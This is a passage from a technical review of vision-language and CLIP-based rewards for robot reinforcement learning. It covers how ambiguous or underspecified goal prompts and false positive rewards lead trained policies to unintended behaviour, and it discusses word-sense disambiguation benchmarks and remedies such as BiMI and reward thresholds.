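The choice of encoder seems to have mattered more than any single addition. Dadas's CLIP-only version beat the organisers' CLIP by 7.5 points, probably because it used OpenCLIP H/14, a larger model trained on the public LAION image collection. Dictionary expansion, the most helpful addition, contributed almost 4 points.

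A larger encoder did not always help. With bigG/14, the largest CLIP model Dadas tried, the complete system scored 76.89%, five items fewer out of 463 than with H/14. Dadas suggests that other settings needed retuning for the new model, but a difference this small could also be chance. Li, Shiue and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenters at SemEval-2023 Task 1*, also found that a small OpenAI CLIP model beat a larger one on the same test.

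Dadas also describes three faults that remained after the additions, but does not count how often they occurred. CLIP gave high scores to images containing the written target or context word. For "blue mood", its top choice showed just the word "blue" on a blue background. CLIP also had trouble with phrases about emotions, actions and events, and it had the bias towards common senses described in the previous section.

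Printed words on the engineer's table could also distort the reward. If the baseball bat came in a box marked "BAT", a frame of the arm holding the box might score higher than a frame of the arm holding the bat.

### When added text helps

In other experiments, adding text had effects ranging from large gains to large losses. Much of this variation comes from which words were tested and who chose the sense.

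Kwon, Garodia and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Meets Definitions*, reported one of the largest gains. Instead of committing to one definition, they weighted all the definitions $D_1, \dots, D_k$ that WordNet gives for the target word $t$. The probability of image $v$ given the phrase $c$ is then

$$P(v\mid c,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(v\mid D_i,c,t)\,P(D_i\mid c,t)$$

The factor $P(D_i\mid c,t)$ measures how well a definition fits the phrase, and $P(v\mid D_i,c,t)$ measures how well the image fits the phrase and definition together. Both are computed from CLIP's embeddings. For "angora city", plain CLIP chose a picture of an Angora cat, while the version with definitions chose the city. Adding definitions raised accuracy from 73.00% to 81.98%.

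Those figures come from the contest's training set, which contains far fewer ambiguous words than the test set. Yin and Huang, citing the Samsung team, report that 73.5% of the training words have a single sense, while 72.2% of the test words have three or more. In Kwon and colleagues' (2023) experiment, words with one sense gained the most, rising from 71.34% to 85.91%. These words need no disambiguation, so the definition probably helped by describing something unfamiliar.

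The score for ambiguous words rose only from 74.07% to 77.15%, and even that gain is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues (2023) also report that the definitions corrected 523 ambiguous examples and made 190 wrong, a net gain of 333. That would equal a three-point rise only if about 10,800 of the 12,869 training examples were ambiguous, far more than the Samsung team's figures suggest.

The gains are smaller on the test set. Yin and Huang put synonyms and a definition into a sentence beginning "This is a picture of" and reached 62.47%, about 2 points above the organisers' baseline. *SAGE* (Kwon, DG and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark by some of the same researchers, reports 60.9% for the 2023 method and 57.7% for plain CLIP.

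Adding a definition of the wrong sense can make a model worse at picking the right image. For "paddle beat", where "paddle" means to spank, the system in *Vision Meets Definitions* gave the definition "walk unsteadily" a probability of 99.95%. Kwon and colleagues also tried definitions written by the language model GPT-3, which defined the fruit when given "lime oxide". Two annotators judged whether 200 of these definitions were correct, and agreed on 166. On those 166 examples, CLIP scored 68.67% without definitions. With definitions, it scored 82.43% where the annotators had judged the definition correct and 66.67% where they had judged it incorrect, though they judged only 18 incorrect.

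Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak (2023), in *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions*, avoided that risk because they already knew the intended sense. ImageNet's creators had linked each class to a WordNet entry. Ogezi and colleagues' method, V-GLOSS, gives that entry to a language model, which describes what the thing looks like. With plain labels, CLIP recognised 0% of the construction cranes and 46% of the birds, because both classes were named "crane". With V-GLOSS, it recognised 76% and 78%. The engineer in the robot arm example is in a similar position, because they know which kind of bat they mean when they write the goal prompt.

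The text also has to describe something visible. When Ogezi and colleagues used WordNet's definitions as class descriptions, CLIP's accuracy on all of ImageNet fell from 71.0% to 44.7%. With one description per class from the V-GLOSS method, accuracy was 72.3%. For example, WordNet defines a corkscrew as a bottle opener that pulls corks, while the V-GLOSS description mentions its spiral blade. The method can also separate classes that look alike. Descriptions contrasting alligators with crocodiles raised average accuracy on the two classes from 36% to 68%.

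In the 2026 study *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting*, a program chose the WordNet definition closest to the phrase and took a weighted average of the phrase and definition embeddings. Giving the definition 15% of the weight raised accuracy on the SemEval test from 58.10% to 58.96%, a gain of four items. Accuracy fell to 56.59% when the definition had 50% of the weight, and to 46.22% with the definition alone. The study attributes the drop to wrongly chosen definitions, which fits the evidence from "paddle beat".

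Short prompts worked better than definitions in the same study. For "bank erosion", the prompts included "a photo of bank erosion" and "bank in the context of erosion", and the program averaged their embeddings. Prompts alone raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.7227 to 0.7506 and accuracy to 62.50%. The study's best mean reciprocal rank, 0.7590, came from a version that also averaged over altered copies of each image and used a CLIP model trained on LAION, so the wording doesn't explain the whole rise. Translating the phrases into Spanish, French or German made the results worse.

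Li and colleagues used a language model to turn each phrase into a full sentence, but the sentences alone barely helped. The best version corrected 36 of plain CLIP's mistakes but got 34 items wrong that CLIP had got right. However, averaging the probabilities from the phrase, three sets of sentences and a Chinese translation raised the score from 57.88% for the phrase alone to 63.93%. The different texts led to different mistakes, and averaging cancelled some of them.

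They also tried generating 50 images of each phrase with Stable Diffusion and choosing the candidate most similar to any of them. This gave the right answer for only 246 of the 463 items. For "breaking wheel", a medieval torture device, some of the generated images showed rock bands. As with the sentences, the method solved some items that plain CLIP missed, in this case 56.

Many of these differences are small for a test of this size. Kwon and colleagues (2026) report a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.5 points for CLIP's accuracy, although comparing two methods on the same items is more precise.

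Their own gain from definitions, which comes from a generative model, is better supported. A language model read the dictionary's definitions of the target word, wrote a definition to fit the phrase, and added visible details such as shape and material. This raised the accuracy of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, from 75.6% to 79.9% on the SemEval test. When the definition was written without the dictionary, accuracy was almost unchanged at 75.8%. This suggests that the gain came from the dictionary's information about senses rather than from extra length alone.

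### Generative models and newer encoders

Recent generative models do much better than CLIP, even without added text. *SAGE* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports 83.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 82.9% for GPT-6-Sol on the SemEval test. A general-purpose model now roughly equals the winning system of 2023, which needed dictionaries and a large image search. Some of the improvement could come from exposure to the test itself, whose images and answers have been public since 2023.

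Contrastive models have also improved. The smaller version of SigLIP2, a newer model with the same general design as CLIP, reached 76.0%, compared with CLIP's 57.7%. CLIP's score is therefore a poor guide to how well a contrastive reward could work with a better encoder, but it still applies to the many reward experiments that use CLIP.

Scores on this test don't transfer fully to other kinds of words. *SAGE* also tests models on named entities, such as "Shadow", which might be a drone, a film or a fictional character. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 73.6% on these and CLIP 48.9%. Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka (2026) review the field in *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* and criticise its reliance on the SemEval benchmark, partly because the benchmark gives only one or two context words, fewer than most real situations provide.

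### Verbs

Most goal prompts describe an action, but only 12 of the 463 target words in the SemEval test are verbs. Research on verbs began earlier, with a slightly different task. In *Unsupervised Visual Sense Disambiguation for Verbs using Multimodal Embeddings* (Gella, Lapata and Keller, 2016), a program received one image and one verb and had to choose the verb's sense from a list. "Play", for instance, can mean playing an instrument or a sport. The paper's dataset, VerSe, covers 90 verbs with 163 senses and 3,518 images.

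Their program compared each sense with a representation of the image. When people had labelled or described the image, embeddings of that text worked best. With only automatically generated object labels, combining text and image embeddings worked best. A reward model is in the second situation, since nobody describes each frame for it.

Few researchers followed up on this work. When Vascon, Aslan and colleagues published *Transductive Visual Verb Sense Disambiguation* in 2020, they knew of only two earlier papers with results on VerSe. Their method started from images with known senses and spread those labels to similar images.

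Kwon and colleagues (2026) turned VerSe into a test of how much a model uses the verb when choosing among ten images. Each item has a photo caption with a target verb, and where possible the wrong images show other senses of that verb. They ran the test with the full caption, then again after replacing the verb phrase with words like "doing something". They also ran both versions after replacing the correct image with another photograph of the same verb sense, usually with different people, objects and setting.

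| Model | Caption's own photo | Own photo, verb removed | Swapped photo | Swapped photo, verb removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 91.7% | 90.7% | 43.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3% | 90.1% | 59.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.0% | 91.2% | 74.3% | 41.3% |

With the caption's own photograph, all three models did well, and removing the verb lowered scores by about one point. The nouns were nearly always enough to find the picture. With the swapped photograph, removing the verb lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 33.0 points and CLIP's by only 3.4.

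The swapped version is a strange test in some respects. In one item, the caption describes a child playing a video game and the correct image shows a child flying a kite. CLIP scores each image against the whole caption, so it will tend to favour images with the right objects, which is usually desirable for a goal prompt. Even people sometimes preferred an image that fitted the rest of the caption better. The drop from removing the verb is more informative than CLIP's low score, because the ten images stay the same. Kwon and colleagues (2026) still caution that the swap changes people, objects and scenery together, so it doesn't fully isolate the verb's effect.

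In a robot task, the objects may be the same in every frame. If an arm is learning to open a drawer, the verb is the main clue that frames of it opening the drawer should score higher than frames of it closing the drawer. A model that gets only 3.4 points from the verb could easily reward both motions.

Kwon and colleagues (2026) turned each expanded definition into yes-or-no questions about the objects, properties and actions in the image, then averaged the probability of "yes" over the questions. This raised the accuracy of Gemma3-12B, a generative model, from 59.3% to 71.7% on the swapped verb test. On named entities, it lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 56.7%, because many questions fitted several candidates equally well. The method also took 3.7 times as long as ordinary scoring in a timing test on the SemEval items, which would matter for a reward that has to score many frames.

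### Ten fixed images and an agent's search

A model can do well on all these tests and still give a poor reward, because each item has only ten images and nobody optimises them against the model. An agent produces its own images, often many thousands, and training pushes it towards the ones that score highest.

If each wrong-sense frame independently had a 1% chance of outscoring the best correct frame, the correct frame would rank first with probability $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$ against nine wrong frames and $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$ against 1,000. Frames from one robot resemble each other, so the real decline would be less steep, but a longer search still gives the model more opportunities for error.

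Accuracy also doesn't show how close the scores are. Li and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.2932 between a phrase and its correct image, and 0.2276 between a phrase and all its candidates. They estimate a change of only 0.01 could noticeably affect accuracy. The contest uses only the order of the scores, but a learning algorithm uses their values, so it can respond to small differences between frames.

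The engineer's problem is in some ways easier than the contest. The arm can reach only what is on the table, and a goal prompt can include more than one or two words of context. But every contest item includes a correct image, while an agent early in training may not have produced an image of the arm holding either bat. What the agent learns at that stage depends on how the model scores images that don't show the goal in any sense of the word.

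## How an ambiguous word distorts the reward and the learned behaviour

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, one for the baseball bat, which the engineer wants, and one for the animal. CLIP's text encoder might turn "a robot arm holding a bat" into the vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points more towards the animal. A frame of the arm holding the baseball bat would be (1, 0), one with the toy (0, 1), and one with both about (0.71, 0.71). For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching components, so holding both gives a reward of 0.6 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.99.

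If the engineer writes "a robot arm holding a baseball bat" instead, the encoder might return (0.95, 0.31). The second number, the animal component, is still above zero because the prompt still contains the word "bat".

| What the arm holds | Reward, ambiguous prompt (0.6, 0.8) | Reward, clearer prompt (0.95, 0.31) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseball bat | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Toy | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.89 |

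Let $\theta$ be the angle between the prompt and the baseball-bat axis. The rewards for holding the baseball bat, the toy and both are then $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\cos(\theta - 45°)$. Holding the baseball bat gets a higher reward than holding the toy whenever $\theta$ is below 45°, but a higher reward than holding both only when $\theta$ is below 22.5°. The ambiguous prompt is at 53° and the clearer one at 18°. A prompt at 30° would pass a check that compared one picture of each object, but holding both would still get the highest reward.

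Only the ordering in this example carries over to real models, because real CLIP scores lie in a narrow band. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared true captions with altered ones on 22,000 pairs, and the median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. The captions were long, and in 43% of pairs the alteration came after the point where CLIP cuts off the text, which partly explains the small gap. Even so, a real model is unlikely to score the toy 0.2 higher than the baseball bat. A wrong ordering can still do harm when the scores are close, because if every episode has the same length, adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

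The example is also simplified in that each frame shows only what the arm is holding. Both bats are on the table, so a real frame would usually show at least part of each.

### What optimisation adds

A classifier chooses between several labels for one image. If the labels are "a bat" and "a cup", it hardly matters that "a bat" leans towards the animal, because an image of either kind of bat should still match "a bat" better than "a cup". A plain cosine reward has no competing label and instead ranks the agent's images by how well they match a single sentence.

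*Reward-Zero* (2026) uses CLIP in this way partly because it takes only about 5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2 seconds for a model that writes a caption. The paper's reward also subtracts a share of the current frame's similarity to the first frame, which penalises an agent for leaving the scene unchanged. Picking up either bat changes the scene, so this term wouldn't distinguish the two senses.

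The agent may also settle on the sense whose object is easier to reach, since rewards add up over an episode. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, the arm keeps whatever it picks up first, and frames before that give no reward. If the arm can grasp the toy at step 10 but the baseball bat only at step 40, the total reward under the clearer prompt is 40 × 0.31 = 12.4 for the toy and 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 for the baseball bat, so the agent still gets more reward for picking up the wrong object.

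Distance can also hide a bad prompt. If the two objects were swapped, the ambiguous prompt would give a reward of 40 × 0.6 = 24 for the baseball bat and 10 × 0.8 = 8 for the toy. The engineer would see the right behaviour and might discover the problem only after someone moved the objects and retrained the arm.

An agent trained on a mixed prompt vector could also learn to show both senses at once, as the image generator that White and Cotterell tested sometimes did. If the prompt says "bat", the agent might hold both a baseball bat and the animal, or perhaps hold one where the other is also in the camera's view.

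### One instruction and two objects

The experiment most similar to the two-bats case used a clearly worded instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials. In another 14.1%, it failed the task but pulled the upper drawer further out.

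Across five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the simulator's record of task completion supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, the latter within the margin of error. Training on RoboReward-8B instead of Robometer also raised both outcomes. On a physical arm, the Robometer-trained policies raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials and success from 10.8% to 17.5%.

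Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving away from where it started. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of a behaviour $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}$$

A behaviour becomes more common during training if it scores higher than the behaviours it can replace, even if another behaviour scores higher still. In the drawer task, most failures made little progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above them, so training replaced those low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

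The formula roughly predicts how often the arm ends up with each bat. Suppose an untrained arm ends up with the baseball bat in 10% of episodes, the toy in 10% and nothing in 80%, and that an empty gripper gets a reward of 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an arm trained on the ambiguous prompt ends up with the baseball bat in about 21% of episodes and the toy in about 57%. With the clearer prompt, it ends up with the baseball bat in about 81% and the toy in about 3%. These numbers depend on invented rewards, but an engineer who tracks only the success rate could miss the fault because that rate doubles even under the ambiguous prompt.

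Testing the reward model's accuracy beforehand might not reveal the fault either. In the drawer task, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer failures were a minority of all failures.

Which behaviours compete with each other depends on what the initial policy tends to do. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube that sat next to a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

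There is less evidence here that an agent learns to show both meanings. Luo and colleagues also counted every trial in which the robot opened the upper drawer, including successful ones. Subtracting the wrong-drawer failures leaves the trials in which it opened both drawers. These rose by about 4.8 points under Robometer and 3.4 under the simulator's reward, so Robometer may have added little.

The drawer results are only an analogy for ambiguous words. "Open the middle drawer" has one meaning in that scene, and Robometer matched it badly. With "a robot arm holding a bat", a high score for the toy would be correct given the wording, so a more accurate reward model would not necessarily remove that score.

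The same difference affects Luo and colleagues' proposed repair. They render each trial again with every object the instruction doesn't name returned to its starting place, then score the new frames. A robot that opened only the upper drawer gets no credit, because the new frames show that drawer closed. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures in both tasks and on the physical arm. For the bats, someone would first have to decide whether the prompt names the toy.

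### When only one sense is reachable

One could argue that the ambiguity does no harm if the toy animal isn't there, because the arm can then earn more reward only by picking up the baseball bat.

With a perfectly clean reward, the objection is right. Let $x$ be the frame's component along the baseball-bat axis, rising from 0 to 1 as the arm completes the task, and let the rest of the frame lie in directions the prompt ignores. The reward is

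$$r = w\,x + \varepsilon$$

where $w$ is the prompt's own component on that axis and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error. A prompt that pointed only at the baseball bat would have $w = 1$, and the ambiguous prompt has $w = 0.6$. If $\varepsilon$ is always zero, both rank every frame in the same order.

If the rewards contain errors, the unreachable sense makes progress harder to detect. It takes up 0.8 of the prompt vector, which leaves a useful slope of 0.6 instead of 1, while the errors stay the same size. Suppose the errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one frame is 0.1 ahead of another in $x$. The better frame gets the higher reward 76% of the time with the clean prompt and 66% of the time with the ambiguous one. To detect the same progress as reliably, the learning algorithm needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many comparisons. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help,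 because it enlarges the errors too.

Errors that don't average out can change which behaviour gets the highest reward, as well as slow learning. CLIP gives an image the same score every time, so if it overrates some pose, the agent can return to that pose for as long as training lasts. For example, a frame of the arm hovering over the baseball bat might have $x = 0.5$, and CLIP might overrate it by 0.4. With the clean prompt, the reward is 0.9 for hovering and 1 for holding the bat, so the arm should still learn to pick it up. With the ambiguous prompt, the reward is 0.7 for hovering and only 0.6 for holding, so hovering now gets the higher reward even though there is no toy on the table.

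The animal direction can also reward weak matches. Under the ambiguous prompt, a slightly stronger resemblance to an animal, perhaps from a dark shape with something like wings, raises the reward more than an equal amount of progress with the baseball bat. It is unknown whether real scenes vary much in this way. The argument rests on arithmetic with an invented vector, and apparently nobody has measured how much reward slope a real ambiguous prompt loses.

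### Rewards for partial matches

Experiments with imperfect language rewards suggest how much such errors matter. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) studied rewards for behaviour that matches only part of an instruction. For instance, an agent told to "cut down the tree" might perform the right action on the wrong object, or the wrong action on the right one.

The experiments used three rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To rule out ordinary neural network errors, they used a simulated reward model that compared the agent's moves with target sequences for each sentence of a walkthrough. All the agents in the table below used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with an added bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The speed measure is wins during training divided by episodes.

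| Language reward | Learning speed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches too, at half pay, in the right order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial matches too, in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained neural network instead of a simulation | 0.069 | 16.7% |

In the version that ignored order, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last sentence, an instruction to walk left to the door. It never fetched the key that opens the door.

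The agent always earned more in total for complete matches than for partial ones, so in theory it should eventually have learned the right behaviour. With an ambiguous goal prompt, even that may not hold, since the agent can earn more for the toy than for the baseball bat. However, the tasks tested were long and had rare rewards. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with a language reward learned faster than those without one.

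To explain these results, Huang and colleagues (2023) offered a theorem that partial-match rewards slow convergence because they shrink the gap in return between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. A later paper by three of the same researchers reprints the proof, labelled "deprecated", after a reviewer found it problematic. One weakness is that the derivation assigns every action the same value, which gives a policy no reason to prefer any action over another.

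### False positive rewards and BiMI

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that false positive rewards, which are high rewards for behaviour that doesn't meet the intended goal, do more damage than false negatives, where the model fails to reward correct behaviour.

The replacement theory treats the language reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much true reward the agent can still collect from state $s$. It builds on an earlier bound for the part of the agent's shortfall that comes from a bad estimate:

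$$\text{bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value in the original task, $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value with the language reward added, and $\beta$ is that reward's weight. The first sum measures underestimates along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$, and the second measures overestimates along the path of the agent's current policy $\pi$.

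If the estimate is suitably cautious everywhere, the second sum is never positive. A false positive breaks that guarantee, and the agent may then visit the overrated states more often, which makes the sum grow. For the bats, holding the toy would be an overrated state. But the argument concerns an upper bound, which the actual shortfall may never approach, and underestimates also raise the first sum.

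Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with a simulated reward model. In one version, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The agent performed worse with the added rewards. However, the map can have far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage doesn't represent the same amount of error in both versions.

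They also trained agents on real CLIP-based rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid and the two-dimensional survival game Crafter. Even after fine-tuning on examples from each game, CLIP rewarded agents in Montezuma's Revenge for falling off cliffs. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards it gave on test examples were correct, yet the agents did worse than agents with no language reward. This may be partly because the instructions listed fixed steps for mining a diamond and gave no advice for a zombie attack.

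Their remedy is BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information. Let $p(l_k\mid\tau)$ be the model's score for how well the agent's recent behaviour $\tau$ fits instruction $l_k$. BiMI pays

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l_k\mid\tau) \ge \hat q\,] - p(l_k),\ 0\big)$$

The threshold $\hat q$ is calculated from examples of correct behaviour and is meant to let at least 90% of them pass. The agent gets the reward once per instruction and gets no reward for scores below the threshold. The term $p(l_k)$ is how often the previous policy passed the threshold for that instruction, so an instruction that seems fulfilled all the time gives a smaller reward.

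BiMI raised the score by an average of 67% for Pixl2R, a reward model that uses a single frame, and 22% for ELLM-, which uses a sequence. The mean of the two is 44.5%, most of it due to Minigrid. The table gives the Pixl2R scores, which combine success rates across subtasks. DEIR is a novelty bonus that doesn't use language.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
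| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R with threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI lowered the score in Crafter, where an agent must drink water repeatedly to survive and the frequency term penalises the repetition. BiMI alone never outperformed DEIR. Combining the two helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in Minigrid compared with DEIR alone. In Crafter, agents trained with both still scored lower than those with no added reward.

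BiMI would probably only partly correct the reward for an ambiguous word. If the engineer calibrated it on frames of the arm holding the baseball bat, which score about 0.6, the threshold would be slightly below 0.6, and the toy would also pass with its score of 0.8. Holding either object would then earn the same reward, since the frequency term doesn't depend on which one the arm is holding. BiMI would remove the toy's advantage without favouring the baseball bat, so which object the arm picked up would depend on which was easier to reach.

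### Thresholds and false positives since BiMI

Other systems also use thresholds. Zhou and colleagues write that BiMI has not solved the false positive problem, although they don't include BiMI in their experiments. They observed that irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, which an agent can accumulate without making progress. Their method records the scores from the first 10,000 steps, sets a threshold at a chosen quantile and suppresses any score below it. Without this step, agents took longer to learn to open a door, and performance on a button-pressing task collapsed during training.

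*VLAW* (2026) also applies a threshold, in this case to a generative reward model that judges whether a robot succeeded. The model output "yes" too often, so the system counts a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives. In both cases the threshold removes weak matches, but the toy is a strong match for "bat", possibly a stronger one than the object the engineer wants.

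Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, describe a case where the agent found an undesired solution and stayed there. They added the CLIP score to a reward for real task success:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{CLIP}}$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of the CLIP score. In a door-opening task, the simulated gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle. It got stuck there and never produced a success during training, so the reward for real success had no chance to correct it. An arm that settled on the toy early could get stuck in the same way.

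FuRL adds a second agent, trained only on real success, that takes turns controlling the robot and helps it escape such positions. Once there are some successes, FuRL also trains two small networks on top of CLIP to score successful frames above unsuccessful ones. This could make the reward favour the bat the engineer means, provided the environment's success signal already distinguishes a baseball bat from a toy.

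Generative reward models also produce false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained only on such a model's scores for a nut-assembly task earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports many failed policies of the same kind with rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini. The paper's own model more often recognised failure and gave low scores, but it also withheld reward from near misses that an agent needs to learn from. This limits the case for preferring false negatives.

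*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both errors from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model awarded 5 out of 5 when a robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only 2 out of 5 when a robot had successfully pulled a drawer open. People would have caught both mistakes easily. But a person who had seen only the prompt might also give full marks to a frame of an arm holding a rubber bat.

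### The missing experiment

None of these experiments used a goal word with two senses, and apparently no other published experiment has either. Huang and colleagues (2024) leave ambiguous instructions to future research. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be misspecified if the text doesn't contain enough information about what the person intends, but they don't test an ambiguous word.

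The closest studies concern underspecified instructions. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses a demonstration to complete the instruction "Stay away", which doesn't mention what to stay away from. In *Text2Reward* (2023), a user asks a robot to open a cabinet without specifying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door, and corrects the reward after watching the trained robot.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run in a simulator. It would need a table with both bats, another with only the baseball bat, and separate training runs for "a bat" and "a baseball bat". Swapping the positions of the objects would separate the effect of the word from the effect of distance. Additional runs, rewarded using the simulator's record of what the arm was holding, would show how much of the error came from the prompt.

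## Goals that leave things out, and failures of vision that resemble them

An agent can earn a high reward for something the author didn't want when the goal prompt is underspecified, just as it can when the prompt is ambiguous. The same thing can happen with a clear prompt if the reward model misjudges the image. These faults need different repairs, and a low success rate doesn't show which one is responsible.

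### How a reward model fills the gaps

*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) treats the goal behind an underspecified instruction as a hidden set of states, $G$, which a robot must infer from the words and its observations. If $F$ is the set of all states that fit the instruction, the instruction is underspecified when $F$ contains states outside $G$. A CLIP reward scores every state without inferring $G$, and the agent moves towards the highest-scoring state it can reach.

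One of Rocamonde and colleagues' prompts, "a humanoid robot kneeling", fits a robot on one knee or on both. Under the idealised formula for CLIP's training loss given earlier, the picture that people are more likely to caption with those words scores higher. Suppose people mention kneeling in captions for 30% of pictures with both knees down but only 10% of pictures with one knee down, where they write about a marriage proposal or a shoelace instead. At a temperature of 0.01, the pose with both knees down would then score about 0.011 higher. If both poses are equally easy to reach and hold, that small gap would be enough for training to favour kneeling on both knees.

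The prompt also doesn't specify how long the robot should kneel, so that depends on the form of the reward. When the reward for each frame is its cosine similarity to the prompt, a robot that kneels longer usually receives more reward. With the binary reward from Baumli and colleagues, the episode ends as soon as one frame passes the threshold, so kneeling for a moment is enough.

The direction the robot faces may depend on the camera. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontal views often get higher similarity scores because more of the body is visible. With a fixed camera, a robot could therefore get a higher reward by facing it.

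"Open the drawer" similarly leaves out how far to open it. Zakharov and Whiteson give it as an example of a short instruction that people can turn into a reward using common sense. A drawer pulled out two centimetres is open, but not far enough for someone to lift out a tray. Photographs captioned "an open drawer" probably show the contents, so a CLIP score might peak when the drawer is about halfway out. The agent would then get no extra reward for pulling it further.

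Reward models trained on robot data can take the missing detail from demonstrations. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the Robometer model used in the previous section's drawer experiment. In recordings of experts, the progress label rises evenly from the first frame to the last, and the last frame counts as success. "Open" therefore comes to mean roughly as far as the demonstrators pulled. Some operators kept recording after they had finished, so the team inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

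The default is often what the author wanted. In one MVR task, a humanoid had to sit on a chair, and the hand-written reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair. It therefore also rewarded leaning on the chair, perching on its edge and sitting on one of its legs. The vision-language model gave those poses low scores, supplying the information about what proper sitting looks like that the hand-written reward left out.

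*LHAW* (2026) offers a way to judge which omissions matter. It removes pieces of information from long task descriptions for AI agents and rates each piece by how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. By that standard, leaving out the number of knees matters only if the engineer cares about the number and the model's default is wrong.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, consider the same gap in image generation. They suggest, among other things, answering an unclear description with several different images. This is harder with a trained policy, because it usually settles on one behaviour and changing that behaviour may require another training run.

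### Why a longer prompt may not help

CLIP may barely respond when the missing detail is added to the goal. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions omit what their writers consider too obvious or irrelevant to mention. For example, people write "a cat and a dog" even when the cat is clearly on the left.

Kamath and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-2B for words about position, number, negation and time. They checked samples by hand, because a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image. Their estimates for the other categories are 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for time and 1.7% for counting. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions.

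They also tested how well models trained on this kind of data choose the right caption for an image. The scores below are for the OpenCLIP model ViT-H/14.

| Detail tested | Accuracy | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position (on, under, left of, right of) | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Before or after an event | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Negation | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Number of objects | 60.0% | 11.1% |

The score for negation is below chance because CLIP tends to ignore "not". In that test, three of the four captions negated something visible in the picture, so a model that ignores "not" gives the wrong captions higher scores. An engineer who writes "a humanoid robot kneeling, not standing" might therefore raise the reward for standing.

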